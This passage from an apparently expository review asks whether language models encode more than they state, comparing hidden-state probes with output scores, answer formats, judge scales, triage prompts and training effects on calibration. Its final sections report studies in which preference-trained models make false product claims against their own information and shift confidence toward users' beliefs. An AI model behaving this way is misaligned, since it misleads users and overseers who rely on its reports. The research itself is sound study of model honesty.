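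Their test of manipulation was lenient. An intervention counted as a success if adding and subtracting the direction had opposite effects on the probability of the correct answer, and if the effects went the same way for most statements. Adding the "true" direction could therefore lower the probability of the correct answer and still count as a success. By this standard, the interventions worked for most models. In those models, the average success rate for the "true" direction was about 80%. The interventions failed for both versions of Gemma 2 9B. So a probe can classify statements well even if adding or subtracting its direction doesn't change the model's output in any simple way.

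### Which output counts as the model's answer?

A multiple-choice question offers at least two ways to get an answer from a model's probabilities. *Lettered scoring* shows the model all the options and compares the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. *Cloze scoring* leaves the options out of the prompt and measures how probable each answer $a$ is as a continuation of the question $q$:

$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(a_t \mid q, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1})$$

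Here $a_t$ is the answer's $t$-th token and $n$ is the number of tokens. Dividing by $n$ keeps long answers from scoring lower just because they are long. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) compares the two methods across 22 models and notes that the lettered format is closer to how people take such tests. Cloze scoring depends more on wording, so a true answer in unusual words can score lower than a false one in familiar words. For example, a model that would readily write "CO2" may give "carbon dioxide" a lower probability. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (2024) noted earlier that a model's results can depend on the scoring method.

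Claims about hidden knowledge depend on how the model's output is scored, because a weak scoring method makes a probe look better by comparison. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, averaged the difference in hidden states between right and wrong answers to 50 questions. They treated this average as a direction and scored new answers by how far their hidden states lay along it. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, this raised Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy from 48% with cloze scoring to 80%. They conclude that the model's hidden states contain more information about correctness than the model uses in its output.

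Their baseline never shows the model the options together, so part of the 32-point gain may come from a weakness of cloze scoring. If lettered scoring also reached 80%, the model could state the information when asked in another way, and the gain would not be evidence of hidden knowledge.

The right baseline depends on the claim being tested. Armstrong and colleagues' method reads one answer at a time, without the alternatives, and cloze scoring measures the model's output from the same information. Lettered scoring also shows the model the alternatives, so the fairest match for it would be a probe on the hidden states from the lettered prompt. But the claim that a model knows more than it says covers anything it can be asked to say, so the baseline for that claim should be the model's strongest output, as Gekhman and colleagues' definition of hidden knowledge requires.

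Armstrong and colleagues' direction stopped helping when the model wrote its own answers. They had the model generate five answers to each TriviaQA question and used the direction to choose one, which gave 35.3% accuracy, compared with 36.0% for the model's single most probable answer. Choosing a correct answer whenever there was one would have given 46.7%. They attribute the failure to the difference in format between short exam options and free text.

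In other studies, the output accounts for much of what probes detect. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for output confidence removed 60.3% of the probe signal on average across 14 models. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding hidden states to an output-based baseline raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06 on multiple-choice questions. The gain was less than 0.005 on a task that asked whether identifiers existed in a database, but the baseline was already close to perfect. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) reports a probe AUROC of 0.842 for one code-writing model, compared with 0.838 for a measure of output confidence. For another model, the probe did slightly worse than the output.

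Part of the overlap may arise because the probe detects the answer the model is committed to. In *Not One Belief* (2026), a probe fitted on the first turn of a conversation and left unchanged followed whichever answer Qwen2.5 7B kept in later turns. Such a probe would appear to detect truth well if the model is usually right.

### The case for hidden knowledge

Researchers who think hidden knowledge is real have a good reply to part of the training objection. Fifty labelled questions can't teach a probe school science, so Armstrong and colleagues' direction must draw on information the model already had. Buckmann and colleagues make a similar argument about economic statistics, where a few dozen labels were often enough for a probe to beat the model's written figures. The probes therefore can't have learned the subject from their labels, but a few dozen labels may still be enough to teach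 a probe the scale, or a stylistic difference between right and wrong answers.

Results on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions, make both explanations hard to dismiss. Armstrong and colleagues saw their largest gains on this benchmark, where Llama 3.1 8B rose from 28.7% to 80.4%. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared probes with the models' confidence on the half of the questions that each model answered most confidently. On TruthfulQA, the probe did better for every model, by a median AUROC difference of 0.18 with one kind of probe and 0.30 with another. The models got 39% of those confident answers wrong, so an overseer who relied on their confidence would have missed many errors.

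A model that has read both a misconception and its correction might well encode the difference and still repeat the misconception. But the gains depended heavily on training with TruthfulQA's own labels. A direction learned from science questions improved three smaller models by only 5 to 13 points on TruthfulQA, while one learned from 50 TruthfulQA questions improved them by 38 to 45. Armstrong and colleagues infer that models represent several kinds of correctness separately. The probe may instead have learned stylistic features of the benchmark's true answers, such as caution or a tendency to deny the question's premise. Testing a classifier trained on the answer text alone would help distinguish these explanations.

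Gekhman and colleagues provide stronger evidence because their experiment blocks several of these shortcuts. Their probe couldn't learn the test facts in training, and it ranked answers to the same question, so recognising hard questions couldn't help. Carmichael's result is also consistent with hidden knowledge. About 40% of the probe signal remained after controlling for output confidence, and no method that used only the output could recover it. That remainder could still include clues from the text, which this control doesn't account for.

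A small experiment in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* comes closest to showing a judgment that the model made but didn't express. The model read an ant's moves on a grid and a proposed final position. The wrong positions were the correct endpoints of other paths, so a classifier that saw only the proposed position scored at chance, 0.50. On short paths, a probe scored 0.70, compared with 0.59 for the margin between the model's two possible answers. On paths too long for the model to follow without writing out the steps, the probe fell to 0.58 and the margin to 0.54.

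The probe's accuracy fell on long paths, where the model could no longer track the moves. It should have fallen less if the probe had been adding up the moves itself, as in the example of heart rate and blood pressure. The probe worked mainly where the model could do part of the calculation, which suggests that it was reading the model's result. However, the experiment compared the probe with only one output margin, and the model might have done better if asked differently.

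## How much of the gap comes from the output format?

The ant experiment comes from a study of where a judgment gets lost between the hidden state and the written answer. In its main test, a small model gave the same answer to every question, but its output scores still put most of the questions in the right order. A correction with one fitted number removed most of the error. Since format had such a large effect here, other reporting gaps may also come from the way researchers asked for the answer.

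### A model that always answers yes

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli gave 600 sets of premises to Qwen3-0.6B. Each set came once with a conclusion that follows from it and once with a false conclusion that differs by a single edit, such as an added "not". The model had to answer YES or NO when asked whether each conclusion followed. It answered YES all 1,200 times, so it was right exactly half the time.

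The *logit margin* is the difference between the model's raw output scores for the two answers:

$$m = z_{\text{YES}} - z_{\text{NO}}$$

The model answers YES whenever $m$ is above zero, and $m$ was above zero for every question. But it was usually higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, with an AUROC of 0.887. A linear probe on the hidden states reached 0.964. The arguments followed 30 logical structures, and Villuri and colleagues always tested the probe on a structure left out of its training data.

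The *threshold offset* is the distance from the average margin to the point where the answer switches, measured in standard deviations of the margins. For this model it was +4.6. In raw units the average margin was roughly 2.9, so the model gave YES about 19 times the probability of NO. For a question two standard deviations below the average, it would still have given YES about five times the probability of NO.

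The probe partly detected how plausible the conclusion sounded. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still reached an AUROC of 0.817. The premises mattered most when the false conclusion was a grammatical sentence with the same words in different roles. On those items the AUROC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

### Moving the threshold

Villuri and colleagues changed the decision rule to answer YES only when $m$ exceeds a fitted threshold $\tau$ instead of zero. They fitted $\tau$ on 29 structures and tested it on the thirtieth, repeating this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%, compared with 89.8% for the probe. Changing the threshold therefore closed nearly four fifths of the gap without using the hidden states.

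Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and needed no labels, but it relies on knowing that half the conclusions are valid. If only a tenth were valid, it would still accept half of all the conclusions. The fitted threshold also depends on the prompt. It gave 77–83% accuracy on other wordings with a similar offset, but only 63–75% on wordings where the offset differed by two standard deviations.

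Adding four solved examples to the prompt had almost the same effect as the fitted threshold. The examples moved the offset from +4.64 to +0.01 and raised accuracy to 81.9%, while the AUROC of the margin barely changed (0.880 before and 0.893 after). The margins with and without examples had a rank correlation of 0.79, so the examples reordered some questions, but their main effect was to move the threshold. Letting the model reason in writing raised accuracy further, to 90.2%. A better threshold can't explain that result, because the best threshold on the original margins would reach only about 81%.

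Villuri and colleagues then varied the wording, the answer labels and the order of the options for five models. Across the 90 set-ups whose labels were meaningful words, accuracy fell as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Some correlation is inevitable because the offset and the answers come from the same margins. The margin's AUROC varied two to eight times less than accuracy did, which is more informative because it shows that changing the prompt mostly moved the threshold rather than changing the ranking.

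### Larger models and letter labels

The threshold problem had disappeared in the two larger Qwen3 models.

| Model | Free answer, accuracy | Margin with fitted threshold, accuracy | Margin AUROC | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 50.0% | 81.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.2% | 92.7% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 94.2% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

The 4B model's answers were already about as accurate as its margins allowed, and the probe was right only slightly more often, at 95.0%. The 8B model did worse than the 4B model because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO and were scored as wrong. Several models were excluded from the evidence-grade study because they similarly failed to give usable grades. Reading the 8B model's margin avoids this problem because the margin exists whatever the model writes.

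Arbitrary labels caused an error that no threshold can fix. When the prompt told the 4B model to answer "B" if the premises supported the conclusion and "A" if they didn't, the margin's AUROC fell to 0.03 with one order of the options. The model separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly but swapped the letters. Fitting a threshold left accuracy at about 50%, while reversing every answer would have made nearly all of them right.

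### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues propose comparing the margin with the probe to find out why a model's answers carry no information.

| Diagnosis | Margin | Probe | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | ranks well | ranks well | a new threshold or a better prompt |
| Concealed | near chance | ranks well | access to the hidden states |
| Absent | near chance | near chance | neither |

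The 0.6B model's gap was mostly miscalibration. A smaller part was concealed information, since the probe's AUROC was 0.076 higher than the margin's. For the 8B model, the difference was 0.008. The long ant paths fit the third diagnosis. The cancer-survival study by Zhan and colleagues fits the first, because the model ranked patients well but its threshold was badly placed.

"Concealed" is the least reliable of the three diagnoses. The test would apply it to the sepsis predictions in Gao and colleagues' study, even though the classifier there may have learned on its own what the patients' vital signs meant. "Absent" is also weak, because it means only that a linear probe found nothing. The reversed letters fit none of the three.

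The offset does not seem to come from instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. Without this training, Qwen3-0.6B already answered YES almost every time, with a margin AUROC of 0.91 and an offset of +2.6. The untuned 4B model had an offset of only −0.2 and was right 91.4% of the time. These figures don't show whether tuning made the small model's offset worse, because the tuned and untuned versions used different prompt formats, and the tuned 0.6B model's margin AUROC fell to 0.60 on the untuned model's prompt.

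### When the model writes its own conclusion

Villuri and colleagues chose one-word answers because longer ones contain clues to whether they are correct. When models wrote the conclusion themselves, probes appeared to predict whether it was right. With keyword matching as the test of correctness, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.856 on unseen structures, but ten features of the written text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness slightly better, at 0.870.

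When two stronger language models judged the conclusions, the share counted as correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%. With these labels, the text features reached 0.947 for the 4B model, compared with 0.818 for the probe. The models often failed by writing fragments, which can be seen in the text without examining the network's activations. Keyword matching had also inflated the probes' scores, since a label based on the words of the answer is easy to predict from any representation of those words.

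A probe's success on open-ended answers is therefore weak evidence of how much a model failed to report. With a one-word answer, researchers can at least measure the ranking in the output and compare it with the probe's ranking.

### Turning the question around

Changing the question can also disrupt the ranking itself. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions and then judge whether their own answers were correct. They fitted a linear probe to the final-layer hidden states for the question "Is the proposed answer correct?" The probe's average AUROC was 0.815, but it fell to 0.650 when they asked "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" about the same answers.

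To remove the effect of the instruction, they took pairs of hidden states for the same item under different instructions and subtracted one from the other. The differences lay mostly along a small number of directions, typically eight. They then removed those directions from the probe's weights:

$$\mathbf{w}_{\text{isolated}} = (I - EE^{\top})\,\mathbf{w}$$

Here $\mathbf{w}$ is the original list of weights, the columns of $E$ are the directions and $I$ is the identity matrix. Finding the directions requires no correct answers, but fitting the original probe does. The pairs did not include the negated correctness question, so that question served as a test. The isolated probe scored 0.802 on it, compared with 0.805 for a probe fitted specifically to that question.

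Most of the isolated probe's 0.137 lead over the models' own answers to the negated question comes from how the researchers asked the question. Those answers had an AUROC of 0.665. Averaged over the negated question and three prompts that reversed the meaning of the answer words or digits, the answers' AUROC was 0.127 lower than under the ordinary question. That implies an AUROC of about 0.79 for the ordinary question, 0.03 below the probe.

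Changing only the answer symbols, for example from Yes and No to A and B, hardly affected the probe's score. Changing their meaning, such as making "No" stand for "correct", lowered the score late in the network. Halfway through the layers, the probe scored about 0.78 whether the question was ordinary or negated. Jang and colleagues conclude that the models had already computed the judgment when the instruction began to interfere with it.

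Their results also show that an ordinary probe can fail because of format. On a safety task, negating the question lowered the probe's AUROC to 0.480, which could easily be mistaken for a sign that the model encodes no judgment. The isolated probe reached 0.891.

### Comparing numbers

The output format may also explain much of a gap in a simpler skill, comparing two numbers. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked seven open-weight models (7 to 8 billion parameters) which number is larger when one is in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. The models were right 50–70% of the time after seeing one solved example, while probes on their hidden states were right 93–99%.

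Llama 2 7B barely answered the question, because it always chose the position that held the right answer in the example. When Yuchi and colleagues swapped the two numbers in the example, it switched to the other position. Mistral 7B showed a weaker form of the same bias. Adding more examples, with the right answer in alternating positions, removed the bias from both models and improved accuracy in all the models, but the small ones still did no better than chance when the two numbers were within about 7% of each other.

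The hidden states also encode how large each number is, so the probes, which were trained on 8,000 labelled pairs, may have done some of the comparing, as in the example of heart rate and blood pressure. For four of the seven models, the probe stayed accurate even when the numbers were too close to tell apart from estimates of their sizes, which suggests that those models had already compared the numbers. Yuchi and colleagues did not report logit margins, so it is unclear how much of the gap a new threshold would have closed.

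### From two answers to four grades

A scale with four grades has three thresholds, compared with one for a scale with two answers. If the thresholds are in the wrong places, a model could order every case correctly and still choose the right grade no more often than chance. This is an inference from the tasks with two answers, and no study above shows it directly.

In the invented example below, a model's internal scores rank eight cases in the same order as the experts do. Cut points at 2, 3 and 4 would separate the four grades perfectly. But the model's cut points are 1.0, 1.4 and 5.0, so it answers "moderate" for almost every case.

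| Case | Experts' grade | Internal score | Cut points 1.0, 1.4, 5.0 | All moved up by 1.0 | Cut points 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | very low | 1.2 | low | very low | very low |
| B | very low | 1.6 | moderate | very low | very low |
| C | low | 2.3 | moderate | low | low |
| D | low | 2.7 | moderate | moderate | low |
| E | moderate | 3.2 | moderate | moderate | moderate |
| F | moderate | 3.6 | moderate | moderate | moderate |
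| G | high | 4.3 | moderate | moderate | high |
| H | high | 4.8 | moderate | moderate | high |
| **Correct** | | | **2 of 8** | **5 of 8** | **8 of 8** |

Two correct answers out of eight is no better than random guessing would do on average. Moving all three cut points by the same amount gets at most five right, because two cut points are too low and the third is too high. Fixing all the errors requires a separate correction for each cut point.

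A language model computes a score for each possible answer rather than applying literal cut points, so a general bias toward the word "moderate" widens the range of cases that receive that grade. Researchers could correct this by adding a fitted constant to each grade's score. The correction would fail if the model mixed up the grades, as the 4B model did with its letters, or if its output scores ranked the cases badly.

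### How the scale changes the score

Studies of language models as judges show that stated scores depend on how the prompt presents the scale. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had five models score answers from 1 to 5, then reversed the order of the rubric or replaced the digits with letter grades or Roman numerals. Each change altered between 16% and 52% of the scores. Roman numerals changed 52% of Qwen3-32B's scores on one benchmark, but the rank correlation with reference scores from GPT-4.1 rose slightly, from 0.696 to 0.716. On another benchmark, though, Roman numerals lowered the correlation between a Mistral model's scores and human ratings from 0.495 to 0.403.

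A rubric works like a multiple-choice question, and some judges are biased towards options in certain positions. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) rotated the five score descriptions so that each appeared equally often in every position. A judge without this bias would choose each position 20% of the time. On SummEval's news summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. The smaller gpt-oss model was biased towards the first. Reordering the rubric changed which of several answers scored highest for 15–41% of prompts. Haldar and colleagues used a Gemma 3 judge of about the same size on SummEval, so the order of their rubric may have affected the judge's scores.

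The range of the scale also matters. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 people and six models scored the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The models' average scores agreed best with the people's on the 0–5 scale and worst on the 0–10 scale. Some of this difference may come from the people, since they too scored every item separately on each scale. But in a separate test of the models alone, scores for summaries and open-ended answers were inconsistent between scales even after rescaling to the same range.

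Models tend to use only a few of the values on a long scale. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to state their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common values made up 78–92% of its responses. Responses also clustered on a scale from 0 to 73, where 71–83% were multiples of five, although only about 20% of the available numbers are. When Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the scale to 60, the models' answers still clustered near 100 instead of spreading over the new range.

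These choices affected how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, so their effect was not limited to misplaced cut points. Dai and Wang measured this separation with a score that adjusts for each model's accuracy on the questions. A score of 1 means the model's confidence used all the information available. GPT-5.2 scored 0.92 on the standard scale, 0.95 on a 0–20 scale and 0.69 on a 60–100 scale. All the models scored higher on the 0–20 scale than on the standard one, but only by 0.03 to 0.08.

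*Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) compared 17 ways of correcting judges' scores to match human ratings. Fourteen reduced the error significantly, but the median rank correlation with the human ratings stayed at 0.494. This result is the closest parallel on a graded scale to the one-number repair.

Moving the cut points can't fix some scales. *Rating the Raters* (2026) estimated where models switch from each level to the next on scales for hateful text. For violence, dehumanisation and genocide, the estimated switching points were out of order, so a middle level may not be the most likely choice at any severity. The models still agreed well about violence, with an alpha of 0.758, so agreement between raters doesn't show that a scale works as intended. Correcting model scores towards human scores also requires the human scores to be stable enough, as *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation*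 (2026) points out.

### Triage in letters and in prose

Output format has practical consequences in triage. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health chatbot, under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the reference answer. Their four-level scale runs from A (stay at home) through B (see a doctor within a few weeks) and C (within 24 to 48 hours) to D (go to an emergency department now). The emergency figure comes from only four vignettes, each in 16 variants. Two are about asthma and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

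Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, 2026) gave the study's 60 basic vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They tested the original exam-style prompt and a rewrite in a patient's words, and had the models answer either with a letter or in prose.

| Prompt | Answer | Under-triage on the four emergencies | Accuracy on all 60 vignettes |
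|---|---|---|---|
| Original | letter | 17% | 81.8% |
| Original, without the answer instructions | prose | 35% | 80.6% |
| Patient's words | prose | 50% | 78.7% |
| Patient's words | letter | 21% | 84.4% |

The 50% figure depends on how two language models, acting as judges, converted the prose answers into letters. Every answer they counted as under-triage was a C. For one ketoacidosis case, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The scale has no level for "today", and the judges had instructions to ignore conditional advice, so they often chose C. When the models that gave the advice had to answer the same message with a letter, they chose D in all 12 runs.

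In an earlier test with a different asthma case, requiring a letter made three of five models less accurate. Each recommended emergency care in all 25 runs when it answered in prose, but in only 0 to 6 of 25 when it had to choose a letter. The other two models were correct in every run in both formats. So neither format reliably shows what a model would otherwise recommend. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also acknowledge that the models generated a new response for each format, so the advice itself may have changed along with the scoring.

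These models were available only through their developers' interfaces, so they couldn't be probed. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) therefore examined three smaller open-weight models on the same 60 vignettes. Probes on the vignette text identified emergencies with an AUROC of 0.95 or more, whether the prompt asked for a letter or for prose. But the two formats were almost certain to give similar results, because the answer instructions came after the vignette and so couldn't affect its hidden states.

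At the last token before a letter answer, the probe's AUROC was lower, at 0.87 for Gemma 3 4B, 0.84 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 for Qwen3-8B. Fraile Navarro and colleagues take this as a sign that format matters most when the model selects its answer. But Qwen3-8B chose an acceptable letter for 45 of the 60 vignettes. The probe read an imperfect reconstruction of a single layer, so it probably missed information the model used.

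Gemma 3 4B is the closest real example of a misplaced cut point. It got 55.0% of the vignettes right when it answered with a letter and 71.7% when it answered in prose. It got fourteen vignettes right only in prose, and in all of them the letter was one level too low. The model chose "within a few weeks" when the right answer was "within 24 to 48 hours". Changing which letter stood for which level raised its accuracy to 69.8%, so most of this error came from the layout of the answer options.

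### What remains untested on expert scales

The output format explains most of the gap in the two-way tasks where researchers measured the output ranking as well as the written answer. It explained nearly four fifths of the gap for Qwen3-0.6B's logic answers and a similar share for Jang and colleagues' negated question. But Qwen3-4B had a gap of less than two points in accuracy, and fitting a threshold closed none of it.

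The best evidence on an expert scale comes from Haldar and colleagues' study of fluency ratings, where a regression on the judges' output probabilities closed 71–82% of the gap. Most other studies of expert grades recorded only what the model wrote. Repeating the analysis on their data would require the probability of every grade, which isn't available for many commercial models. It would also require enough expert-graded cases to fit several cut points and test them on new cases. The margin is also harder to define, because phrases of different lengths, such as "very low" and "low", don't have directly comparable probabilities.

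Misplaced cut points alone can't explain the result for medical evidence. Suppose a model's output scores ranked the claims as well as the median probe did, with a rank correlation of 0.342, but bad cut points put 80% of the claims in one grade (the most that Tayebi Arasteh allowed) and the rest in an adjacent grade. The stated grades would still have a rank correlation of about 0.24 with the reference grades, but the actual medians were close to zero. Either the models' output scores never ranked the claims that well, or the prompt disturbed the ranking, as the negated questions did.

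## How much of the gap comes from training, and can training close it?

A model's answers may also convey less than its hidden states encode because of what its training rewarded. Preference training makes models overconfident, but in the closest matched comparison, about two thirds of the calibration error in their stated percentages was already there before any tuning. Further training can make stated confidence much more informative. Almost all of this evidence concerns confidence in answers rather than grades on an expert scale, so applying it to grades takes some inference.

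### What training rewards

Developers train a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, which produces a *base model*. Instruction tuning then trains the base model on example answers, and *preference training* trains it further using people's choices between pairs of answers. Often a second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict those choices, and reinforcement learning trains the main model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

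This process could push a model to misreport if people prefer confident and agreeable answers, because the reward model will then learn to score such answers highly even when they are wrong. Tests that give no credit for expressing doubt can have a similar effect. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Under right-or-wrong marking, a model with a 10% chance of guessing a birthday correctly scores 0.1 on average if it guesses and 0 if it says "I don't know".

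Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$, and taking away $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points, so a model with a 60% chance of being right would lose 3 points on average by answering. This is a good explanation of why developers who choose models by benchmark scores would end up with models that guess. But Kalai and colleagues did not train models under the two marking schemes, so they did not measure how large the effect is.

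A model could also misgrade without any pressure to do so, because it lacks the skill, as a doctor new to the scale might. Ordinary training has no step that rewards matching GRADE reviewers or triage nurses, so the model may never learn which of its internal signals should lead to "low" and which to "moderate".

It's unclear how pressure to sound confident would distort expert grades, because a model can sound confident while saying "the certainty of this evidence is very low." Pressure to please should make grades too generous, which fits models' inflated review scores but not the judges' harsh fluency scores. A missing skill could cause errors in either direction.

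### Calibration before and after tuning

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 included an early and influential comparison of the model before and after reinforcement learning. Its charts, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, plot how often the answers A to D were right against the probability the model gave them. The pretrained model was well calibrated, and reinforcement learning made its calibration worse.

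*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why pretraining should produce calibration. Suppose a base model puts 70% of its probability on one answer to each question in a set, counting all wordings of that answer, but those answers are right only 60% of the time. Lowering those probabilities would improve its predictions of the text, so pretraining pushes the model to lower them. This works only if the model can estimate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up with each answer. Preference training doesn't push toward calibration in this way, because it rewards answers that people like rather than accurate probabilities.

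They tested this by sampling 50 answers to each question, grouping them by meaning and treating the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 experiments, nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, while many tuned models were overconfident. Among three versions of Mistral 7B, the one with preference training was clearly worse calibrated than both the base model and the version with only instruction tuning. But *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that instruction tuning alone made models overconfident on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The two results may differ because Nakkiran and colleagues used open-ended questions.

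The theory covers only text similar to the pretraining data. It gives little reason to expect calibrated evidence grades for claims like those from Trialstreamer, since hardly any documents grade such claims.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much tuning contributes to the gap. It compares six base models with their tuned versions on MMLU, measuring confidence in all four options of each question, using four formats. It also tests the tuned models with and without the chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into turns. The table gives the expected calibration error, averaged over the six models.

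| Confidence measure | Base | Tuned, no chat template | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer letter | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |
| Probability of "true" | 0.096 | 0.272 | 0.288 |
| Stated category, "very low" to "very high" | 0.340 | 0.453 | 0.501 |
| Stated percentage | 0.393 | 0.548 | 0.608 |

Tuning made every measure worse, but the base models' stated percentages were already poor. Tuning and the chat template together added 0.215, about 35% of the final error of 0.608. The choice of format made a larger difference. In the base models, asking for a percentage instead of reading the probability of "true" added 0.297. (The letter probabilities are a less fair comparison because they have to sum to 100% over the four options, which rules out being overconfident about all of them.)

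Some of the base models' error may come from trouble understanding the request for a percentage. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues don't report an AUROC, so we can't tell how well the percentages ranked right options above wrong ones. Only a quarter of the options were right, so a model could get an error of 0.608 by stating about 86% for every option.

They also found that tuned models' stated confidence in the same answer was 18 percentage points higher, on average, when the prompt presented it as the model's own rather than the user's. Presenting answers as the user's improved calibration, but three quarters of the options were wrong, so anything that lowered confidence in every option would have improved it.

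Tuning may also make models more sensitive to wording. In *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), the base version of Llama 2 was well calibrated on individual phrasings of a question, while the chat version's answers varied more from one paraphrase to another. Some of the format effects in tuned models may therefore result from their training.

### What reward models prefer

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favour confidence. They paired identical answers and added a random confidence score to each, from 7 to 10 for one copy and from 0 to 3 for the other. The reward models consistently gave higher rewards to the copy with the higher confidence score, whether the answer was good or bad.

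Preference training had the expected effect. Leng and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10, and the ratings were spread widely before preference training but clustered near the top afterward. In their own training runs on six datasets, standard preference training generally increased accuracy but also increased calibration error and lowered AUROC. The lower AUROC matters more because correcting the stated numbers wouldn't raise it.

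Other studies found that reward models penalise verbal doubt. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), all the reward models preferred direct wrong answers, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer opened with an expression of uncertainty. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes earlier work in which reward models scored plain statements above both hedged and emphatically certain ones, which suggests that they penalise hedging more than they reward emphasis.

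This bias could affect how models write about medical evidence. GRADE reviewers use "may" to signal low certainty, so a reward model that penalizes the word would push a model towards wording that signals stronger evidence. This is an inference from results on general questions, and it applies more to prose than to answers that pick one of four grades.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that preference training can lead models to adjust their confidence to match the user's beliefs. It argues that training will keep damaging calibration as long as developers don't measure it.

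### When claims stop following the facts

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test of whether preference training separates what a model says from the information it has. A model acted as a shopping assistant and had private information about whether the cheapest product had a feature the user wanted. The paper compares Llama 3 8B before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. The table shows how often the assistant claimed that the product had the feature.

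| What the assistant's information showed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Part of this is a change of threshold, like the small model's bias towards YES on logic questions. Suppose the assistant makes the claim whenever an internal score is high enough, and the scores for present and absent features follow bell curves of equal width. Lowering the threshold enough to raise the rate of true claims from 87.5% to 97.8% would have raised the rate of false claims from 11.8% to about 37%. The false claim rate rose to 67.9%, so the claims also came to depend less on whether the feature was present.

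Liang and colleagues measured this dependence with a "Bullshit Index", which is 1 minus the size of the correlation between the model's belief and its claim. The index rose by 0.285 after training. They conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, not confused about it. But they measured "belief" as the probability of the first token when the model answers a multiple-choice question about the feature, so the index compares two kinds of output.

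None of these before-and-after comparisons used hidden states. The GPT-4 charts and the Bullshit Index used token probabilities, Nakkiran and colleagues used repeated answers, Leng and colleagues used written scores, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used both token probabilities and written confidence. These studies show that preference training changes outputs, but not whether a probe of the hidden states would still recover the information the outputs lost.

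Training can open such a gap. After developers tuned a model to withhold medical information, probes recovered most of its lost performance. But training doesn't have to be the cause. Qwen3-0.6B had a bias towards YES before instruction tuning, and an untuned Qwen2.5-7B showed the same gap as its tuned version on questions about cause and effect.

### A reward for honest probabilities

Developers could instead reward a model for stating accurate probabilities. A *proper scoring rule* gives a forecaster the best expected score for stating the probability they actually hold. The Brier score is one example. Let $y$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let the reward be 1 minus the squared distance between the stated probability $q$ and $y$. If the model's real chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward is

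$$p\left[1-(1-q)^2\right] + (1-p)\left[1-q^2\right] = 1 - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2$$

Only the last term depends on the stated confidence $q$, and it is zero only when $q$ equals $p$. If a model has a 70% chance of being right, its expected score is 0.79 with a stated confidence of 70%, 0.75 with 50% and 0.70 with 100%.

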